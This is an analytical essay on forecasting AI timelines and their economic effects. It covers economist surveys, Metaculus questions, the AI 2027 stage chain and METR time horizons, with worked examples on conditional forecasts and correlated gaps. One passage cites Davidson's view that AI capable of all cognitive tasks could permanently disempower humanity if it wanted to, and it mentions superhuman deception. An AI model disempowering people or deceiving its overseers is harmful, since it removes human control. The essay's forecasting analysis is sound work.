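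Two of the forecasts on Cunningham's list show why this is plausible. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will be profitable within ten years. With average savings of 27% on labour costs, productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI automates every task within 20 years, and forecast growth of about 18% a year and a fall in wages of about 85%.

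The number of tasks explains only part of that difference. If AI automated every task at Acemoglu's average saving, the gain would be about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. This figure is very rough because Acemoglu's method suits small changes, but it is still far below 18%. The rest of the difference comes from how much cheaper each task becomes and whether machines can multiply like other capital. Cunningham could fairly reply that AI able to do everything would save far more than 27%, in which case the disagreement is also partly about capability.

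A model's result can also differ from what its builders expect. Epoch AI's model produces 30% growth, but its lead author, Erdil, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thought such growth would take longer and that the model might be wrong.

### Separating disagreement about pace from disagreement about effects

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. If Y is growth and S is the scenario for AI, then

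Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S]).

E[Var(Y|S)] is the average variance in growth that would remain if forecasters knew which scenario was coming. Var(E[Y|S]) is the variance in expected growth across scenarios. Its share of the total variance measures how much a forecast of AI progress helps predict growth.

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. They disagree only about what rapid progress would do.

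| | Expects a modest effect | Expects explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth if progress is rapid | 4% | 20% |
| Expected growth otherwise | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation if rapid | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation otherwise | 1 point | 1 point |
| E[Var(Y\|S)] | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Var(E[Y\|S]) | 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 18² = 51.84 |
| Share explained by the scenario | 29% | 97% |

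The second forecaster could infer nearly everything about growth from the date of rapid progress, while the first could infer rather little. How useful a date is for predicting growth therefore depends on the forecaster's view of AI's effects, which readers cannot learn from the date.

The economists in the study resemble the first forecaster. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each economist's answers, pooled the curves, and then separated each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists. The shares for growth in 2025–2029 were as follows.

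| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all because they expect it at different times. For growth, disagreement within a scenario is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. For participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% for disagreement within a scenario and 0.2% for disagreement about which scenario will happen.

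The middle half of economists put the chance of the rapid scenario between 6.7 and 20%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that difference changes an overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9 to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

These economists would be less certain about growth if very capable AI arrived. The standard deviation of their pooled forecast for 2025–2029 rises from 1.49 points overall to 1.98 points if AI progress is rapid.

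Economists on the institute's regular expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the main sample did, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Because the two groups contain different mixes of experts, the comparison is weak evidence about how opinions changed, but it does show that a group can expect faster AI progress without making different economic forecasts.

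### How far the result reaches

The samples are small and may not be representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey, and the final sample included only two people from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, which had little effect on the main results. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept people's forecasts too close to the past.

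The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%, and expected growth was about 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate progress. That range could move an overall forecast by about a quarter of a point, twice as much as disagreement about the chance of rapid progress. Separating the two scenarios would narrow the gap, but disagreement about effects would probably still be larger, since economists' growth forecasts within a scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

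More seriously, "disagreement within a scenario" includes ordinary disagreement about the economy. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists might differ because of immigration or trade. The result is good evidence that AI's pace explains little of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the effects of *highly capable* AI explain most of it.

Each scenario also combines office work with robotics, which raises the same difficulty as the earlier dispute over bundled scenarios. Economists who departed from the description of rapid progress usually assumed that AI's cognitive skills would advance faster and robots more slowly. In a weak-links model, slow robotics could hold back the whole economy, so two economists who seem to disagree about economics may be assuming different AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this explains little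 of the result, because most people departed from the description in the same direction.

The scenarios end in 2030, 20 years too early for the 2050 forecasts. A forecaster could expect slow progress until 2030 and superhuman AI in 2035, and the resulting job losses would then count as an effect of slow progress. The 2030 growth figures mostly avoid this problem, but the 39.7% for participation in 2050 probably includes much disagreement about AI's pace after 2030.

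Finally, Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year so that a few experts' much higher answers would not dominate the variance. In the invented example, cutting the second forecaster's 20% to 10% would reduce Var(E[Y|S]) from 51.84 to 10.24. The cap is reasonable for describing what typical economists expect, but it removes much of the dispute with people who expect explosive growth. Cunningham may still be partly right about that dispute, since he was comparing published forecasts at both extremes.

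### Growth figures can miss the change

Even someone who knew exactly what AI would produce might not be able to work out GDP growth, as Philip Trammell explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product's output, weighted by that product's share of spending. When a product becomes abundant, its share of spending may fall, so its growth would count for less.

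In his example, an economy produces only food, and production grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. Once music accounts for 80% of spending, measured growth is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. Growth has fallen by almost two thirds, although people have as much food as before and music too.

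Trammell thinks that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. Some of the survey's most optimistic respondents also doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world. A forecaster who cares about living standards should therefore ask directly about income, health or working hours.

### Metaculus's questions about life after AGI

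Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI*, launched in July 2024, contains 33 questions about the effects of AGI at a fixed interval after its arrival. This is a sensible way to ask about effects, because a forecaster can answer without choosing a date for AGI. Unless they specify otherwise, the questions assume that AGI does not cause human extinction.

Few people have answered the questions on world growth and American employment. Metaculus showed the following medians, with the middle half of each forecast in brackets.

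| Reading | Annual world growth | Forecasters | Share of Americans in work | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.5% | not shown | 47.6% (23.4–59.7%) | 16 |
| 2025 | 9.4% (3.9–23.3%) | 32 | 37.5% (24.2–52.5%) | 23 |
| 2026 | 7.4% (3.4–11.6%) | 35 | 39.7% (17.7–55.6%) | 28 |

By comparison, Metaculus had 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters for each of its two main AGI dates, more than 50 times as many. The top of the middle range for growth halved between the last two readings, although only three people had joined. Some forecasters may also have changed their minds, but in such a small group, a few people can change the result a lot. A newspaper should not report 7.4% as if it were as well supported as the date.

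The medians suggest a much larger effect on work than the economists expect. About 60% of American adults have jobs today, so a fall to 39.7% would eliminate roughly a third of those jobs within five years. The economists forecast 55% labor force participation in 2050, even after rapid AI progress. The two groups were imagining different AI, and Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in the subject.

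Metaculus also forecasts employment by calendar year. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that American employment is expected to fall about 3% by 2035, with unemployment among young graduates rising from 6% to 12%. One forecaster expects slow change because the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, even after their work had become obsolete.

This is hard to reconcile with the platform's other forecasts. Its median for "general AI" is November 2030, which implies about an even chance that five years will have passed since its arrival by late 2035. If a third of jobs had gone by then in half of cases, and none in the rest, the average fall would be about 17%, not 3%. The questions have different forecasters, and one can't strictly combine medians in this way. But a ministry that took the date from one page and the effect from another would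 plan for job losses several times larger than Metaculus forecasts directly.

### Stating a date with its conditional effects

A reader can reasonably infer the direction of some effects from the date alone, because every group in Karger and colleagues' survey expected faster AI progress to mean higher growth and lower participation. To infer the size of those effects, the reader needs a conditional forecast, which estimates them assuming AI has crossed the threshold. The reader also has to allow for the possibility that AI does not cross it.

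Suppose a ministry wants to know the chance that labor force participation will be below 55% in 2040. Transformative AI counts as having arrived when AI can do any fully remote job as cheaply and reliably as a person. The figures are invented.

| When AI crosses the threshold | Chance | Chance of participation below 55% in 2040, given that arrival date | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 60% | 18% |
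| 2031–2035 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Later or never | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 31% |

A headline about this forecast might mention only the 70% chance that AI arrives by 2040. The chance of the large fall in participation is less than half that, mainly because firms need time to adopt the AI.

Keeping the columns separate also makes the forecast easier to update. If the forecaster changed the arrival chances to 55%, 15%, 10% and 20% because of a new model, the total would rise to 41%. If firms adopted AI faster than expected, the forecaster might keep the original arrival chances and raise the first three conditional chances to 80%, 60% and 20%, which would bring the total to about 44%. A ministry that followed only the arrival date would miss the second change.

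The forecast should also state which policies it assumes. The economists in the survey expected a universal basic income to lower participation by two points by 2030 and a job guarantee to raise it more than any of the other five policies. People who agree about effects can still prefer different policies. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists.

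The ministry's forecast might read: "There is a 55% chance that AI can do any remote job by 2035. If AI can do so by 2030, there is a 60% chance that participation will be below 55% in 2040. If it still can't by 2040, that chance is 5%. These figures assume no job guarantee or basic income." If AI crossed the threshold in 2029 and participation was still 61% in 2040, the ministry would know to question the forecaster's view of adoption before the forecaster's view of AI.

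## Using several dates instead of one

A ministry that attaches conditional effects to an arrival date still treats the arrival as one event. Some forecasters divide the arrival into stages and date each one or estimate the time between them. Others track a continuous measure of ability that has no threshold. Either approach can show how much warning people will get, but both need more estimates than forecasting a single date.

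### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's measure of takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but one isolated success, such as driverless cars, might take AI past 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI would add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

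The Open Philanthropy report estimates the gap in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation, human effort alone raises effective compute about threefold a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens this to 12 years. Assuming that AI does part of the research shortens it to five, and trying many combinations of the uncertain inputs gives a median of three.

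Davidson's own forecast also has a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The range is so wide that the median alone is a poor guide to how much warning there will be.

We can't yet tell whether the forecast is right, because nobody knows whether AI has reached the starting point. That point depends on the share of tasks AI could readily do, which Davidson expected to be hard to measure. Revenue is not a reliable measure, since firms may not yet use AI for all the work it could readily do. Two forecasters could therefore accept the three-year median and still disagree about whether the three years have begun.

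The framework also can't predict when some of the abilities that matter most for safety, such as superhuman deception, will arrive. But Davidson thinks that by the time AI could do all cognitive tasks, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, and that superintelligence would follow within a year.

Metaculus's 28.1-month gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence starts from a much lower level of ability, and its length depends partly on when somebody runs the video-game test. If nobody ran the test until superintelligence was close, the recorded gap would be shorter even though AI had progressed no faster.

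### The *AI 2027* chain

The scenario *AI 2027* follows AI from full coding automation to superintelligence over one year. Some of the stages have since been redefined, and the dates are now revised every few months.

| Stage | Meaning | Earlier forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Before the next stage, if the order holds |
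| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | Likely during 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 10% chance before 2028 (Kokotajlo, early 2026) | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | AI is far beyond people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2034 (the group's model, December 2025) | About a year away in one simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |

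The November dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and the April date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, so these are the "could" dates that annoyed Ord.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained their preferred way of dating the automated coder. They estimate "uplift", meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They subtract one, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now U and has to reach 20, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

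d × log₂(19 / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. But if uplift was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the result is 44 months, or spring 2030. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April, and the AI Futures Project calculates a doubling time of about 3.6 months from their answers. Those two figures would give June 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the first stage by almost three years.

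The dates changed sharply in November because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

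The evidence is hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that timelines should get shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

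The scenario's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. By August they estimated 70–90%. In November they judged that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgements could be right, since the grading covers many measures and the November comparison covers only one. Writing down intermediate stages made these checks possible years before anyone could judge a forecast of superintelligence. The dates were still unstable, and a single report brought the researcher stage forward by about a year.

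### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't need a threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from how long each task took people. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 80%. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the AI system takes, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

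A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it, so accurate headlines about the same model can give very different figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%.

When the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

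The experts' answer implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. But growth had already sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January data, estimated it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The experts seem to have based their forecast on an outdated trend, although a newer estimate was available.

By late 2026 the 80% horizon had almost certainly passed the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still 3.6 months. The week is probably a 50% horizon, so it isn't comparable with the experts'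 forecast. If the 80% horizon had also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would be about 12 hours in early December.

Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, imply lower estimates of the 80% horizon, roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. The median expert had expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. On Naam's figures, a model with an eight-hour horizon may already exist.

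Naam's main argument is that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. In data from inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure, a gap of five doublings that would take only 18 months to close at the benchmark's pace. The more serious objection is that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October. If it doubled once a year, closing the gap would take five years.

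TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's data, the success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. An analyst who looked only at the 80% line would miss most of that improvement.

Work that depends on judgement is a separate case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. A laboratory could therefore have AI that writes a week's worth of code but can't decide which experiment is worth running.

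Anyone who wants a date from the time horizon still has to choose a threshold. The AI Futures Project originally used the horizon to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, but came to see this as a weak method because it was unclear which horizon was long enough, or whether any finite one would be. The measure is good for tracking progress from month to month, but it doesn't show when that progress will affect jobs or security.

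### What splitting costs

Every additional stage requires another estimate, often of something hard to measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. The AI Futures Project found that replacing Kokotajlo's value for this parameter with Lifland's increased the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. A forecaster who gives only one date also relies on some view about this but leaves it unstated, so critics can't dispute it.

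Detailed numbers can also look more certain than they are. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't tell how much more it could do.

The August update to the *AI 2027* forecasts has a similar problem. It estimated when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, using coding uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizon, and got very similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for greater confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Three months later they moved their forecasts substantially.

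Stages may also arrive out of order or almost together. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on problems with checkable answers, although AI had not yet reached the automated coder stage. Part of the second stage may therefore have come before the first was complete. If a superhuman researcher arrives in late 2027, a 35–65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028 leaves little time between the two, and one new model could pass both thresholds at once.

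A chain can also omit delays between its stages. Until August, the group's model left out the time it takes to train a new AI system after researchers improve the algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely. To allow for other delays that nobody had thought of, Halstead gave a 25% chance that going from an automated coder to top-expert AI can't take less than six months.

Finally, readers may remember only one date even if a forecaster publishes several, as they did with "2027". The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026) described the separate stages, but its headline called them a "doom timeline". Forecasters therefore have good reason to choose one date carefully for a press release, but not to skip working through the stages themselves.

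### Adding three uncertain gaps to a first date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate coding in January 2029, give or take two years. The forecaster expects AI to automate AI research one year later and to be able to do all office work two years after that. Half of office jobs are then expected to disappear within another four years. The standard deviations of these three gaps are one, one and two years. With these invented figures, the mean date for the job losses is January 2036.

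If T is the first date and G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the gaps, the final date is D = T + G₁ + G₂ + G₃. Its variance is the sum of the four variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. The four variances add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, which a forecaster who assumes independence would take as the variance of D. The table shows how much the covariances matter if everything is normally distributed.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of D | 80% interval | Chance of D before 2030 |
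|---|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 3.2 years | Start of 2032 to start of 2040 | 3% |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | 4.8 years | Late 2029 to early 2042 | 11% |
| T has a correlation of −0.25 with each gap, and the gaps are independent | 2.4 years | Late 2032 to early 2039 | 0.7% |

If the true correlations are positive, assuming independence makes the forecast too narrow. In this example, a labour ministry would estimate the probability of job losses before 2030 at just over a quarter of its true value.

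Davidson's model gives two reasons to expect a positive correlation, meaning that an early first date would tend to come with a short gap. If AGI is easy to build, there is less distance between AI that does 20% of tasks and AI that does all of them. AGI would also arrive while developers were still using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs, so they could speed up by using more.

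The correlation could also be negative. AI might automate coding early because it was unusually good at code, and still have a lot to learn about other work. Early coding automation might also alarm governments enough to slow the next stages. In either case, assuming independence would make the forecast too wide.

Independence can also change the median total. Suppose each of three gaps has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all three are short is only 0.6³, or about 22%. The most likely result is that exactly one is long, and the median total is 12 years, whereas adding the three medians gives three years. If all three gaps instead depend on the same thing, so that they are all short or all long, the median total is three years, but there is a 40% chance that the total is 30. A forecaster who publishes a chain of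 dates should therefore say how the gaps are related, or simulate the whole sequence instead of adding medians.

### A rule for splitting

Two effects need separate dates if they call for different actions and the gap between them is longer than the time needed to change course, and one date is enough otherwise.

If both effects call for the same action, a second date doesn't change the plan. If the actions differ but the dates are too close together to handle the effects one at a time, the planner has to start preparing for both before the first arrives. If the dates are further apart, the planner can deal with the first effect, watch what happens and then turn to the second.

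Automated AI research and mass unemployment require very different actions. Before AI takes over AI research, a government might want security rules for laboratories, outside testing or an international agreement to slow development. Mass unemployment calls for income support and retraining. The labour ministry in the earlier example needed four years to pass a law and staff a scheme, so it should use separate dates if it expects the two events to be more than four years apart.

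The gap is probably longer than that. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while in Scott Alexander's most likely scenario, AI doesn't automate more than half of jobs until the late 2030s. The difference between these forecasts is only a rough guide to the gap, because they come from different people and Alexander didn't expect AGI until 2031. But if the ministry expects a gap of eight years with a standard deviation of four, the chance that it exceeds four years is about 84%, and using two dates is clearly worthwhile. The ministry could still draft the law early, which takes little effort, in case the gap is short.

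A ministry that expected firms to adopt AI within two years would reach the opposite conclusion from the same research date. Two years is less than the four it needs, so it should treat automated research as its deadline and start at once. In both cases the conclusion depends on the estimate of adoption, and more precise forecasts of AI research wouldn't help much.

*AI 2027* originally used a "superhuman coder" threshold, which the AI Futures Project describes as similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger. A laboratory would respond to either by protecting its models from theft and checking AI-written code more carefully. If the thresholds were three months apart and better security took a year to install, the laboratory would have to start installing it well before either threshold was reached. The two thresholds therefore fail both parts of the rule, and the laboratory should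 keep whichever it can observe more easily.
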